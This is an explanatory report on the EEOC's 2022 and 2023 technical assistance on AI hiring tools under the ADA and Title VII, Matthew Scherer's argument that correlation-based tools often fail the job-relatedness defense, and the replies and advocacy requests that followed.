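# Matthew Scherer on EEOC and Federal Agency Guidance on AI in Hiring

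## US hiring-discrimination law and the EEOC's two documents on AI

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the US agency that enforces federal laws against job discrimination. In May 2022 and May 2023 it published two documents on how those laws apply to automated hiring tools, meaning software that scores, ranks or screens job candidates. These tools include programs that scan resumes for keywords, chatbots that question applicants and reject those who lack a set requirement, video-interview programs that rate facial expressions and speech, and online games that produce a "job fit" score. Both documents interpret laws that already covered paper tests and interviews, and neither created new duties.

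Matthew Scherer pressed the agency to go further, arguing that many of these tools have too weak a link to the job to survive a discrimination claim. Scherer had been a "management-side employment lawyer", a description Cullen quoted in *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach* (2025), but had also represented employees, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Matt Scherer* page. Scherer then joined the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit, as senior policy counsel for workers' rights and technology. Scherer has since left CDT, and in November 2026 The Nation's *Matthew Scherer* (2026) page listed Scherer as a senior fellow at the Open Markets Institute and resident for artificial intelligence at the Roosevelt Institute.

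### Disparate impact under Title VII

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It covers intentional discrimination, called disparate treatment. It also covers disparate impact, which occurs when an employer applies the same practice to everyone, but the practice disadvantages a protected group and the needs of the job do not justify it. Disparate impact claims do not require proof of intent. The Supreme Court recognized them in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991.

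A disparate-impact case has up to three steps, which the EEOC laid out in *Select Issues* (2023), the later of its two AI documents.

1. The challenger identifies a particular practice and shows that it selects one group at a substantially lower rate than another. The EEOC's example is a physical agility test for all applicants. Does it screen out women disproportionately?
2. If so, the employer must defend its use of the practice as "job related for the position in question" and as a business necessity. Lawyers call this the job-relatedness defense. The employer can meet it by showing that the test is necessary to safe and efficient performance of the job, and the test has to assess skills as they relate to that job, not skills in general.
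3. If the employer succeeds, the challenger can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, such as another test that predicts performance about as well and excludes fewer members of the group.

Unequal selection rates therefore require an employer to justify its test, but they are not a violation in themselves. An employer with good evidence supporting the test may keep using it.

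Employers have long turned to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted together in 1978, for details of the first two steps. The guidelines cover how an employer should check a test for adverse impact (the same thing as disparate impact, for practical purposes) and how it should gather evidence of validity, which here means the degree to which the test measures or predicts the ability to do a job. In January 2023 testimony to the EEOC, *Confronting the Threat of Employment Discrimination in the Algorithmic Age*, Scherer (2023) pointed out that the guidelines do not address disability discrimination, age discrimination, or the full scope of sex discrimination, and that the agencies had never updated them to incorporate modern scientific standards on validation and fairness.

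The future of the Uniform Guidelines is now in doubt for a different reason. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact interpretations, including the guidelines, rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. EEOC Chair Andrea Lucas had requested the opinion. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the office also found that the validation requirements "radically deviate" from the statute's business-necessity defense and that common selection procedures should be presumed lawful. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC planned to rescind its part of the guidelines too. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that the agency had not yet issued a rule but projected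 final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The disparate-impact provision remains in Title VII, and courts do not have to accept the Justice Department's view of it.

### How the ADA differs

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) bans disability discrimination by employers with 15 or more employees. Both the ADA and Title VII use the phrase "job related and consistent with business necessity", but an ADA claim is quite different from a Title VII claim.

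The central idea is "screen out", which the EEOC defined in its first AI document, *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022). Screening out happens when a disability keeps a person from meeting a selection criterion, or lowers their performance on it, and they lose a job opportunity as a result. This is unlawful if the person could perform the essential functions of the job, with a reasonable accommodation where the law requires one. A claim can concern a single applicant and does not require comparing the selection rates of two groups.

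The employer's defense is also harder. The employer must show both that its use of the criterion is job related and consistent with business necessity and that no reasonable accommodation would let the person perform as the criterion requires. Criteria based on safety have a separate defense. A reasonable accommodation is a change in how things are usually done, such as a test in another format, extra time or a quiet room. An employer can refuse an accommodation that would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense, and it never has to lower production standards or drop an essential function of the job.

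This makes much of the usual bias testing ineffective for disability. The EEOC observed that when a vendor advertises a tool as "bias-free", the vendor has typically compared average results by race or sex and adjusted the tool to shrink the gaps. But disabilities differ from one person to the next, and the employer generally cannot know which of its test subjects have one. Even a properly validated tool can give the wrong result for an individual. In the agency's example, a video game that tests memory may be accurate for most people, but a blind applicant with an excellent memory cannot see the screen and so cannot reach the passing score of 90 percent.

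### The May 2022 document on disability

The EEOC published its ADA document on May 12, 2022. In the accompanying press release, the EEOC (2022) named three main concerns: accommodation, screening out people with disabilities, and questions that draw out medical information.

The EEOC told employers that an applicant who says a medical condition may make a test difficult has requested an accommodation, even without using legal terms. For example, a timed knowledge test that requires a keyboard would measure dexterity as well as knowledge for an applicant with limited manual dexterity. The employer has to offer that applicant an accessible version, such as one with spoken answers, unless doing so would cause undue hardship. If no accessible version is possible, the employer must consider a different test of the same knowledge.

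The EEOC gives examples of how these tools can screen out people with disabilities. A chatbot that rejects everyone with a significant gap in employment will reject a person who stopped working for medical treatment. Software that infers problem-solving ability from speech patterns is unlikely to score an applicant with a speech impediment fairly. The least obvious example is a personality test that looks for candidates who resemble the employer's most successful workers. An applicant with posttraumatic stress disorder might score badly on ignoring distractions, and that score might be accurate for an ordinary open office. But the law may entitle the applicant to a quiet workstation or noise-cancelling headphones, and a test based on how people perform in typical conditions doesn't measure how the applicant would perform with them.

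Until it makes a conditional job offer, an employer may not use a tool that asks questions likely to reveal a disability or seeks information about an applicant's impairments or health. In the EEOC's view, asking whether friends describe the applicant as "generally optimistic" is not a disability inquiry, even though pessimism can accompany depression. But if an applicant with major depressive disorder loses the job because of the answer, the employer may still have screened that person out unlawfully.

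Buying the tool from a vendor does not relieve the employer of responsibility. Suppose a vendor administers and scores a test for the employer. If an applicant tells the vendor that a medical condition makes the test difficult, and the vendor does nothing, the employer is likely responsible even if it never heard about the problem. The EEOC suggested that employers ask vendors whether they had made the interface accessible and checked if the traits the tool measures correlate with particular disabilities.

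The agency closed with "promising practices", its term for voluntary steps. It urged employers to tell applicants in plain language which traits a tool assesses and how, because people cannot ask for an accommodation to a test they do not understand. An employee who dictates to a computer, for instance, will not know to object to a productivity score based on keystrokes unless the employer discloses how the score is calculated. The agency also advised employers to pick tools that measure only abilities truly necessary for the job, and that measure them directly rather than infer them from correlated traits. If the job involves writing reports, the employer should be wary of a tool that compares an applicant's personality with that of successful report writers, because a disability can give someone who writes good reports an unusual personality for a report writer.

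That last piece of advice applies well beyond disability, since many machine-learning products work by finding correlations. The EEOC said only that employers "may wish" to follow it, and Scherer later asked the commissioners for further guidance stating that a correlation alone does not make a tool job-related.

The Justice Department released a shorter companion on the same day, because it enforces the ADA against state and local government employers, while the EEOC covers private employers and the federal government. *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring* is a plain-language overview with public-sector examples. In one, a county evaluates applicants with facial and voice analysis, which may screen out qualified people with autism or speech impairments. The department still had the document posted in July 2026.

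### The May 2023 document on Title VII

A year later, on May 18, 2023, the EEOC published a second document, covering race, color, religion, sex and national origin. It addresses only the first step of a disparate-impact case, the question of unequal selection. It expressly excludes the question of whether a tool is a valid measure of job-related traits, and it doesn't address intentional discrimination.

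The EEOC starts from the premise that an automated hiring tool can be a "selection procedure". The Uniform Guidelines define that term as any measure or procedure an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision, so they apply to software that makes or informs a decision about hiring, promotion or firing. The law still covers a tool's score when a recruiter reads it and then makes the final choice. The EEOC added that a tool can have an adverse impact on a group defined by a combination of characteristics, such as race and sex for Asian women.

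The agency repeated its 2022 position that an employer may be liable for a tool that an outside company designed or runs. It suggested that employers ask the vendor whether anyone had evaluated the tool for substantially lower selection rates. An employer could still be liable if the vendor wrongly assured it that the tool was fine.

To decide when a rate is "substantially" lower, employers often use the four-fifths rule from the Uniform Guidelines. They calculate each group's selection rate (those selected divided by those who applied), then divide the lower rate by the higher. A result under four-fifths, or 80%, suggests adverse impact. The EEOC worked through a personality test that an algorithm scores:

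| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 80 | 40 |
| Advanced to the next round | 48 | 12 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 30% |

The ratio is 30/60, or 50%, which is well under the 80% threshold and could be evidence of discrimination against Black applicants. With the White rate unchanged, at least 20 of the 40 Black applicants would have had to advance for the tool to meet the threshold.

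A tool that passed the four-fifths rule could still have an adverse impact. The EEOC called the rule "merely a rule of thumb" and gave reasons from the Uniform Guidelines. When an employer makes many selections, a smaller gap may still indicate adverse impact. If a tool advances 60% of 10,000 applicants from one group and 50% of 10,000 from another, the ratio is 83%, which passes. But the tool rejects 1,000 more people from the second group than from the first, a difference that chance would almost never produce. Resume software can easily screen this many applicants, so this weakness matters more for automated tools than it did for most paper tests. The ratio also misleads if the employer's reputation has discouraged members of a group from applying, because it leaves out people who never applied.

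Courts had reached similar conclusions. The EEOC cited *Isabel v. City of Memphis* (2005), in which a federal appeals court rejected the argument that compliance with the four-fifths rule proves the absence of adverse impact. It also cited *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), in which another federal appeals court declined to use the rule for a test with a large sample. Judges often look instead at statistical significance, which measures how unlikely a gap would be by chance alone. The agency therefore warned that it might not treat compliance with the rule as sufficient when someone filed a charge, and it suggested that employers ask vendors which standard they had used.

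The document's final question is what an employer should do if it finds adverse impact while developing a tool. The employer can generally adjust the tool or choose another. The EEOC saw this as an advantage of software, because developers often produce several versions that work about equally well. Having several versions also creates a risk, because an employer that considered a less discriminatory version and did not adopt it may face liability. In a note, the agency referred readers to *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the 2009 Supreme Court case on how the duty to avoid disparate impact can conflict with the ban on intentional discrimination, but it did not try to resolve the conflict.

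### What legal force the documents had

Both documents were technical assistance, the least formal kind of advice the agency gives. The EEOC (2016) has described its types of publications in a public bulletin. The types differ mainly in who approves them and how courts treat them.

| Kind of document | Who approves it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation under express authority from Congress | Majority of commissioners, after public comment | Binding |
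| Interpretive regulation | Majority of commissioners, after public comment | No new rights or duties; courts follow it if it persuades them |
| Commission guidance | Majority of commissioners | Official agency policy without the force of law; courts follow it if it persuades them |
| Technical assistance | The Chair | Explains existing positions; no new legal duty |

Congress gave the EEOC power to write binding regulations under the ADA, but under Title VII it can write them only on procedure. So even a unanimous Commission could not have issued a binding Title VII rule on, for example, how much validity evidence an automated hiring tool needs, although it could have issued a similar rule for disability.

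The EEOC's procedures also limited what the two documents could contain. Under a rule that the agency published in the Federal Register (2020), the commissioners must vote on any guidance that takes a legal position for the first time or changes an existing one. If a document only restates settled positions, the Chair circulates it to the other commissioners for at least five days and can then approve it alone. A document's identifying number includes "CV" if the commissioners voted on it and "NVTA" if they did not. The AI documents are EEOC-NVTA-2022-2 and EEOC-NVTA-2023-2, so neither was put to a vote. Without one, Chair Charlotte Burrows could not have gone much beyond existing law. Each document opens with a notice that its contents "do not have the force and effect of law" and ends with a statement that the information is not new policy. The limit on unvoted guidance helps explain the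 cautious wording throughout, such as the suggestions about what employers "may want to" ask or "may wish to" avoid.

The difference also affects how an agency withdraws a document. The EEOC withdrew its 2024 guidance on workplace harassment at a public meeting in January 2026, where Lucas and Commissioner Brittany Panuccio outvoted Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, according to Manatt's *EEOC Eliminates 2024 Harassment Guidance*. By then, the two AI documents, which the Commission had never approved by vote, had been off the agency's website for a year.

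## Scherer's argument that many AI hiring tools are not job-related

In written testimony submitted on CDT's behalf for the EEOC's January 31, 2023 hearing on AI and employment discrimination, Scherer said that automated hiring tools "rarely, if ever," try to measure directly whether a person can perform the essential duties of a job. Scherer argued that many of these tools would therefore fail the job-relatedness test, leaving employers with no defense if the tools had a disparate impact. The argument covers both tools that score abstract traits and tools that pick their predictors by correlation alone.

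### The person for the job

Scherer began with the words "for the position in question", from the job-relatedness defense in both Title VII and the ADA. He took them to mean that the employer must link a test to the duties of the specific job it is filling. Evidence that the test picks out generally capable people would not be enough.

This reading draws on *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required new employees in all but its lowest-paying departments to have a high school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers. The Supreme Court ruled against the company because it had not shown that either requirement was related to performance in those jobs. The Court wrote that a test "must measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

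*Griggs* is good authority for requiring a link to the job, but it is less helpful on what kind of evidence proves that link. Duke Power had shown no such link, so the Court did not have to decide whether a strong statistical correlation would have justified the test. Most of the disagreement over Scherer's argument is about that open question.

Scherer acknowledged that an employer has to justify a tool only if it has a disparate impact or screens out someone with a disability. A useless test that does neither doesn't violate these parts of the law.

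### Tools that score abstract traits

Scherer first criticized software that supposedly rates candidates on qualities such as "empathy", "influence" and "personality". He argued that if such a tool has a disparate impact or screens out disabled workers, the employer cannot defend it, because the score is not tied to the duties of any particular job. The tool would measure the person in the abstract rather than the person for the job, a distinction the Supreme Court drew in *Griggs*.

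The testimony's example was HireVue, a company that sells video interviews and game-based assessments. In March 2022, HireVue published an "AI Explainability Statement" to tell customers and candidates how and why it uses AI (HireVue, 2022). The UK's privacy regulator had reviewed the statement. Scherer argued in a post on CDT's website that the statement mostly failed to explain what the product does, and that the competencies HireVue claimed to measure were "not moored to the actual responsibilities and functions of specific jobs".

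HireVue gives a different account in a summary of the 2022 statement, where it said that it agrees on the competencies with the employer and trains its AI on human interviewers' ratings of candidates' answers. It also argued that asking everyone the same questions and scoring the answers by the same standard reduces bias. HireVue's *AI Explainability Statement* (2025), a later version, adds that even entry-level jobs require a mix of competencies, cognitive abilities and personality types.

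That reply has some force. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers can use "construct validity" to justify tests of fairly abstract characteristics if those characteristics are important for success in the job. A hospice that tests applicants for empathy could probably make that case. Scherer's claim that employers cannot defend generic trait scores is therefore too broad, although it is a good objection to a vendor that sells the same score for every position. An employer would still have to show that the particular job requires the trait and that the software measures it.

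Koenig and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence on measurement. They brought together six peer-reviewed studies of selection systems in real organizations and found that machine learning can score what candidates say or write in narrative answers. This makes such scores harder to dismiss as noise, but it doesn't establish that a given competency matters for a given job.

Scherer relied on CDT's *Algorithm-driven Hiring Tools* (2020) to show the harm these tools can do. The report examined how resume screeners, games, video interviews and personality tests can affect people with disabilities, and what legal liability employers may face for using them. Scherer also cited it for discrimination based on race, sex and national origin, though its subject is disability. In a submission to California's employment regulator, CDT (2021) said that most companies with more than 100 employees required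 a personality test, and that over 100 companies used one facial-recognition program that had analyzed more than a million people's interviews.

HireVue had already announced in 2020 that its algorithms no longer considered facial expressions, according to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021), and an outside audit gave it mostly good marks for its efforts against bias. Such results would help an employer at the first step of a Title VII case, but they would not address Scherer's objection, which concerns the second step.

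### Tools that choose predictors by correlation

Scherer also criticized the way many machine-learning tools are built. A developer typically starts with records of current or past employees and chooses a "criterion", a measure of success such as supervisor ratings or sales figures. The algorithm then searches for "predictors", such as years of experience or schools attended, that correlate with the criterion, whether or not they have any logical or causal connection to the work. Scherer argued that this leads to two kinds of error. Testing specialists' names for both refer to the "construct", which is whatever the test is supposed to measure, in this case the ability to do the job.

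Construct deficiency means that a test doesn't measure part of what the job requires. Suppose a company screens marketing specialists with a program that learns which words in resumes are associated with good job performance. Even if it learns from thousands of qualified specialists, it can't reliably judge interpersonal skills from a resume, so its scores leave them out. The words it does find may also be poor evidence, because a term can appear on many successful marketers' resumes without being the best sign that someone can do the work.

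How much this matters depends on how the employer uses the score. A typing test also leaves out most of an office job, but an employer can reasonably combine it with an interview. Scherer allowed for this by objecting to companies that "over-rely" on an incomplete tool. The professional standards for employment tests are more lenient and count a test as job-related if evidence connects it to "some important aspect of work behavior". In *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, a 2019 law review article on algorithmic hiring, Scherer, King and Mrkonich had argued that this definition is too weak for court, where a test must measure a representative set of job behaviors.

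Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores partly reflect something other than the job. One of Scherer's examples is a spoken communication test whose results depend on how well people read and write English. Algorithms are prone to this error for two reasons.

Some correlations with performance arise by chance. If a data set contains 1,000 attributes unrelated to performance, about 50 will still pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance. Developers can catch many of these by testing the model on fresh data, but Scherer and colleagues doubted that this would remove them all from very large data sets.

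The other is demographics. If musical taste differs by race, and most of a company's best performers are of one race, then musical taste will correlate with performance there. New data from the same workforce would show the same correlation. Scherer cited an article co-written by one of the commissioners, Keith Sonderling, which makes the similar point that an algorithm may find a correlation with job success that is not causal.

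The testimony then quoted a hypothetical from the 2019 article. A company trains a tool to recognize good software engineers from its best current engineers, who are mostly white men. They probably share traits that have nothing to do with engineering, and the tool learns to treat those traits as signs of good work. This hurts other applicants in two ways:

- The tool is less accurate for women and nonwhite applicants whose attributes differ from those of the current engineers, so it overlooks some of the ablest.
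- The women and nonwhite applicants it does rank highly may have scored well because they share the irrelevant traits. They are less likely to be the strongest candidates from their groups, so the company is less likely to hire and keep them.

The company can unintentionally reinforce its existing demographics. Friedman (2023), in *Testimony of Gary D. Friedman*, told the same hearing about a similar, earlier case at Amazon. The company had trained a screening tool on ten years of resumes, mostly from men, and abandoned it after it marked down applicants who had attended women's colleges or played on a women's chess team.

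### Turning advice into rules

Scherer praised two of the voluntary "promising practices" in the EEOC's 2022 ADA document: measuring only abilities the job truly requires, and measuring them directly. Each addresses one of the two problems he criticized.

Employers could ignore both suggestions, which appeared in a document about disability alone. Scherer asked the full Commission to turn the first into "a rule that the EEOC will enforce", saying that the plain terms of the discrimination laws required it. For the second, Scherer wanted guidance stating that correlation alone does not establish job-relatedness. The employer would need other evidence or an explanation of why the attributes should predict a candidate's ability to perform essential functions. Since Title VII and the ADA use the same phrase for job-relatedness, Scherer saw no reason to limit these principles to disability.

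This would still have let an employer rely on a statistical link if the employer could also give a sensible reason for it. For example, it is easy to explain why knowing a programming language predicts success as a programmer, but not why the make of a person's car would.

Extending the principles to all workers is difficult partly because "essential functions" is a term from the ADA that Title VII does not use. Scherer and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the ADA's link between essential functions and business necessity was "mostly foreign to Title VII jurisprudence", and they proposed importing it. They also found that courts in Title VII cases generally reject tests that an employer cannot connect to specific, key aspects of performance, so the difference between the two statutes may be small in practice. Another obstacle is that the EEOC could write a binding rule of this kind only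 under the ADA. Scherer requested formal rulemaking, "if practicable", only on how employers should analyze impact and validity under that statute.

### Does current law already reject correlation alone?

The Uniform Guidelines are the main difficulty for Scherer's argument. Friedman, who represents employers at the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, quoted their standard to the commissioners: a procedure must be "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of job performance". On its face, that makes a good correlation sufficient. Scherer and colleagues read the guidelines the same way in 2019, writing that an employer can establish validity through a criterion-related study, which compares test results with job performance, without any other kind of validity evidence.

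But such a study has to meet strict conditions. The employer must analyze the job and identify its critical or important duties, then choose performance measures that represent them. It must also test people who resemble the applicants. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a study that compared test scores with supervisors' ratings, because no one could tell what the supervisors had been judging. *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) is closer to Scherer's point. An employer defended height and weight minimums for prison staff as indicators of strength, and the Court said it could have tested strength directly.

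These cases rule out careless correlations, but they don't settle what happens when the study is careful. A developer can build a tool by blind search and then validate it properly on new workers, using measures from a real job analysis. Scherer's examples are mostly about how developers build tools, while the guidelines are about how employers validate them. Under Scherer's proposed rule, a tool that passed a careful study would still need an explanation of why its predictors work, which the guidelines do not clearly require.

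Other witnesses also treated the point as unsettled. Kim (2023), a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, described current law in *Testimony of Pauline Kim* as incomplete and its application to these tools as uncertain. She then asked the EEOC to "clarify" that employers cannot rely on statistical correlations alone to defend a tool that has a disparate impact. The computer scientist Venkatasubramanian (2023), in *Testimony of Suresh Venkatasubramanian*, wanted a stricter test than Scherer's, one requiring research to show that the data used causally influence the outcome.

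In his testimony, Scherer presented the rule as the "proper interpretation" of existing law, but conceded that the Uniform Guidelines "do not adequately address" tools built on correlation. For Title VII, the rule is best understood as a proposed interpretation that is reasonable but untested. The argument is stronger under the ADA, because the guidelines don't cover disability and the employer's defense already depends on essential functions. Rescinding the guidelines, as the EEOC now plans, would remove the text that most clearly contradicts Scherer, but it would hardly help his argument, because the Justice Department objected in its 2026 opinion that the guidelines require too much validation from employers.

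### Replies from testing specialists and employers' counsel

Testing specialists agreed with some of this argument. Nancy Tippins spoke for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, the professional body for psychologists who study work. *Testimony of Nancy T. Tippins* (2023) states that "a correlation alone is not sufficient to indicate relevance". Tippins also warned against a common shortcut, in which an algorithm scores applicants by how closely they resemble a group of "good" employees. Without further evidence, employers should not treat these scores as predictions of job performance.

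Tippins differed on the remedy. The society's answer is job analysis, the study of duties that the guidelines also require. It shows what abilities a job needs and helps explain how a predictor relates to them. The rigor required depends on the test and its purpose. Predicting absenteeism or turnover typically requires less justification, because those outcomes matter in every job. On this view, an AI tool can meet the same standards as any other test, and Tippins thought such tools were promising as "systematic, unbiased" predictors.

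Tippins conceded that meeting the standards can be difficult. AI tools often use hundreds or thousands of predictors, too many for experts to review one by one, and no one designed those predictors to measure a specific skill. Some tools also update themselves whenever new data arrive, so two applicants may receive scores from different versions. These problems support Scherer's doubts about many current products, but they don't show that employers could never validate those products.

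Friedman replied that the realistic alternative is human judgment, which may be worse. In a study of hiring for police chief, evaluators who preferred a man without a college degree said that "street smarts" mattered most. When researchers switched the names, so that the man had the degree, evaluators said that degrees mattered most. An algorithm applies the criteria it is given and cannot change them afterward to justify a preferred candidate. Friedman added that companies can at least audit software, which is extremely hard to do with people's unconscious bias.

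Friedman's best evidence was a study by Bo Cowgill of Columbia Business School, which, like Scherer's hypothetical, concerned software engineers. A large company trained an algorithm to predict who would pass its interviews. Candidates whom the algorithm picked and humans did not were 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer. The algorithm also increased hiring of women, racial minorities, and candidates from less prestigious colleges. This is the opposite of the result in Scherer's hypothetical, and it shows that training on past decisions does not always reproduce the existing workforce.

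But success in those results meant passing an interview and getting an offer, not doing the job well. Friedman's other examples have similar limits. Pymetrics, a vendor of game-based assessments, reported that its products had improved diversity at client companies. It also paid for an audit, which found that its algorithm satisfied the four-fifths rule. As Friedman acknowledged, the audit did not show that the tool chose the most qualified candidates, and it did not examine combined groups such as Black women.

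The comparison with human judgment is a good policy argument for allowing these tools, but only a partial legal defense. A tool that is fairer than the recruiters it replaced can still have a disparate impact that the employer must justify. Better group averages also do little for a disabled applicant whom a particular test screens out. In *Screened Out*, Luria, Scherer and colleagues (2024) studied disabled workers who took digital hiring assessments and concluded that the assessments created accessibility barriers and potentially discriminatory outcomes. This supports the disability part of the argument, but it is not independent evidence because Scherer is a co-author.

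### How Scherer's position changed after 2019

Scherer wrote the 2019 article while working at Littler Mendelson, a law firm that represents employers. His co-authors, Allan King and Marko Mrkonich, were shareholders in the firm. Both documents give nearly the same account of what can go wrong with correlation, but their recommendations are quite different.

| | 2019 article | 2023 testimony |
|---|---|---|
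| View of the tools | An "unprecedented opportunity" to remove human prejudice, despite real risks | A serious discrimination risk, especially when they rely on "aimless correlations" |
| Correlation with job performance | Can be enough if the employer chose and weighted job-related criteria properly and took reasonable steps to exclude irrelevant factors | Not enough without an explanation of why the predictors should work |
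| Need for more than correlation | A likely feature of future standards | The proper reading of existing law |
| Protection for employers | Safe harbors for two ways of reducing bias | None proposed |

The safe harbors were meant to protect employers from claims of intentional discrimination when they adjust a tool to make it fairer. One covered adjusting a model during design until it predicts performance about equally well for every group. The other covered training the model against a second algorithm that predicts each applicant's race or sex, and penalizing the model whenever that prediction is correct.

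Other proposals in the article would also have helped employers. One would have replaced tests of statistical significance with a looser standard of reasonableness, because even a gap of half a percentage point can be statistically significant in a large enough pool. Another would have let an applicant who found a less discriminatory model successfully challenge an otherwise valid tool only if the employer had considered that model and rejected it. The testimony did not repeat these proposals and instead recommended a set of civil rights standards that would require employers to use the least discriminatory procedure available.

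Neither document purely states Scherer's personal views, since one had two co-authors and the other was written for CDT. Still, the change matters in practice for the most complex models. The 2019 article warned that deep learning can turn its inputs into forms no person can interpret, and that showing why each one is relevant might be "cumbersome at best and infeasible at worst". The article treated this as a reason to give employers clearer standards and safe harbors. Under the rule Scherer proposed in 2023, an employer that could not explain such a model would lose if the model had a disparate impact, however well it predicted performance.

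## What Scherer and CDT asked federal agencies to do, and who disagreed

Scherer's proposed rule on correlation was one of many requests. Between December 2022 and January 2024, CDT and its allies also asked federal agencies for independent audits, notice to applicants, more guidance and more investigations. Scherer made some of these requests in testimony, CDT made others in written comments, and the longest list came from a coalition that included CDT.

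### The Civil Rights Standards

In December 2022, CDT and several civil rights groups published the Civil Rights Standards for 21st Century Employment Selection Procedures, a set of model rules for all formal hiring tests, whether or not the tests use software. CDT wrote the standards with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the American Association of People with Disabilities, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the National Women's Law Center and Upturn. In January 2023, Scherer offered them to the EEOC as a resource for its enforcement plan and future guidance. By then, 13 organizations had endorsed them.

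Under the Standards, an independent auditor would examine a tool before an employer used it and periodically afterward. The auditor would analyze each job, check the tool's validity and its risk of discrimination, and look for valid methods that discriminate less. The employer would then have to use the least discriminatory procedure available. Under Title VII, the person challenging a procedure has to find the better alternative.

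The Standards would also ban some tools outright. Scherer gave facial analysis and personality testing as examples at the January 2023 hearing, according to the EEOC's unofficial transcript, *Navigating Employment Discrimination in AI and Automated Systems* (2023). Banning personality tests would go further than current law, which lets employers try to justify them.

Applicants would receive a short description of how the tool works, how to raise concerns and how to get an accommodation. Regulators and workers' advocates would get detailed audit summaries, and companies would keep fuller records in case of an investigation. Vendors and employers would share responsibility for audits and be jointly and severally liable for discrimination, so a worker could recover the full amount from either.

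### Scherer's answers to the commissioners

The commissioners' questions were mostly about cost and practicality. Vice Chair Jocelyn Samuels asked how applicants could have a right to human review without losing the efficiency employers want from software. Scherer answered that employers would have to give up some efficiency. He said the review could still be fairly quick, with a recruiter checking the tool's recommendation and the factors behind it instead of starting over. Scherer thought human review mattered most for underrepresented groups, whose skills may show up in ways an automated system misses.

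When Samuels also asked about records, Scherer said existing rules require employers to document hiring outcomes, but typically not how they chose a tool, how it operates, or what they told applicants about accommodations.

Commissioner Keith Sonderling asked about small businesses. The Standards would excuse them from auditing their existing employment practices, partly because they have too few employees and candidates for useful statistics. If a vendor's tool discriminated at a small employer, the vendor alone would pay. Scherer reasoned that the vendor would then make sure its customer used the tool as intended.

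Burrows asked whether auditors might go easy on the companies that pay them. Scherer agreed that this was a serious risk and cited Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. He suggested strict independence rules, a ban on auditors selling their clients other services, and public data on how often each auditor finds discrimination. The EEOC would certify the auditors, since it could not realistically audit every company itself. Scherer accepted that these measures would slow innovation somewhat but thought the protection was worth it.

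Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, was more confident that companies would stop hiring an auditor once its poor work became known. That seems optimistic, because a company may prefer a lenient auditor, and rejected applicants rarely learn enough about a tool to expose a bad audit.

### CDT's comments on the enforcement plan and on worker surveillance

The EEOC was then revising its Strategic Enforcement Plan, which sets its enforcement priorities for several years. It had published a draft in January 2023 and accepted comments until February 9, according to the human resources association SHRM (2023). In comments dated that day and signed by Scherer and Ridhi Shetty, CDT (2023) praised the draft's attention to technology and asked for several additions.

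CDT wanted the final plan to include a promise of guidance on how Title VII and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act apply to automated hiring tools. The EEOC's only document at that point covered disability, and CDT worried that employers would think its advice on test quality protected only disabled workers. In its comments, CDT repeated Scherer's objections to abstract traits and bare correlations. It also asked for best-practice guidance on audits, because many of the audits vendors had published were "not worthy of the name" and served mainly as marketing.

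CDT supported systemic investigations, which examine practices that affect many workers, and commissioner charges, which let a commissioner open a case without a worker's complaint. Applicants often do not know that software has assessed them, so an agency that waits for complaints will miss many cases.

The comments also covered "bossware", CDT's term for software that monitors and manages people at work. CDT argued that when this software enforces a fixed pace or penalizes breaks, it tends to screen out disabled workers who need those breaks. It can also hurt workers who are pregnant or breastfeeding, or who stop to pray. CDT cited a 2021 finding by Washington State's labor department of a "direct connection" between Amazon's monitoring and discipline systems and musculoskeletal disorders. The finding is good evidence that the pace of work injures people, but weaker evidence of discrimination,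 for which CDT relied on the reasonable inference that a rigid pace is harder on people with disabilities.

CDT raised the same concern with the White House. On June 29, 2023, CDT and the nonprofit Governing for Impact led a coalition response to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's request for information on worker surveillance. The groups recommended that employers tell workers about electronic monitoring and explain how to request accommodations. They also asked the EEOC to coordinate with the Labor Department, which enforces the law on breaks for nursing mothers.

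### The coalition letter of January 2024

The ACLU's *EEOC priorities on automated systems and technological discrimination* (2024) is a January 25, 2024 letter to Burrows from CDT, the ACLU, Governing for Impact, the National Women's Law Center, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and Upturn. It sets out the groups' joint position, not Scherer's personal views.

In 2021, several of these organizations had asked the EEOC for informal guidance. They now wanted formal guidance or rules, approved by a vote of the full Commission. They argued that a vote would make courts more likely to adopt the agency's interpretations and give employers "a much stronger incentive" to heed them. The benefit would probably have been modest under Title VII, where even formal guidance or rules would not have been binding, and greater for a rule under the ADA.

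The groups wanted much more detail than the existing documents gave. They asked for guidance on how often employers should retest a tool, how to judge whether a less discriminatory alternative is comparably valid, and when to offer another kind of assessment without waiting for a request. They also wanted the EEOC to state that the ADA requires employers to tell applicants in advance what a tool measures and how. In 2022 the agency had only recommended this as a promising practice.

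Other requests were meant to help workers and investigators find out what employers were doing:

- "Know your rights" fact sheets would cover monitoring as well as hiring tools. The EEOC had already published a short tip sheet for workers, but only on the ADA.
- Commissioners would open more investigations themselves, and the agency would use its authority to conduct technical studies.
- Employers would keep records of how they respond to accommodation requests.
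- Employers would have to collect data on everyone whom a targeted job advertisement or similar technique evaluates, including people who never see the advertisement and so never apply.

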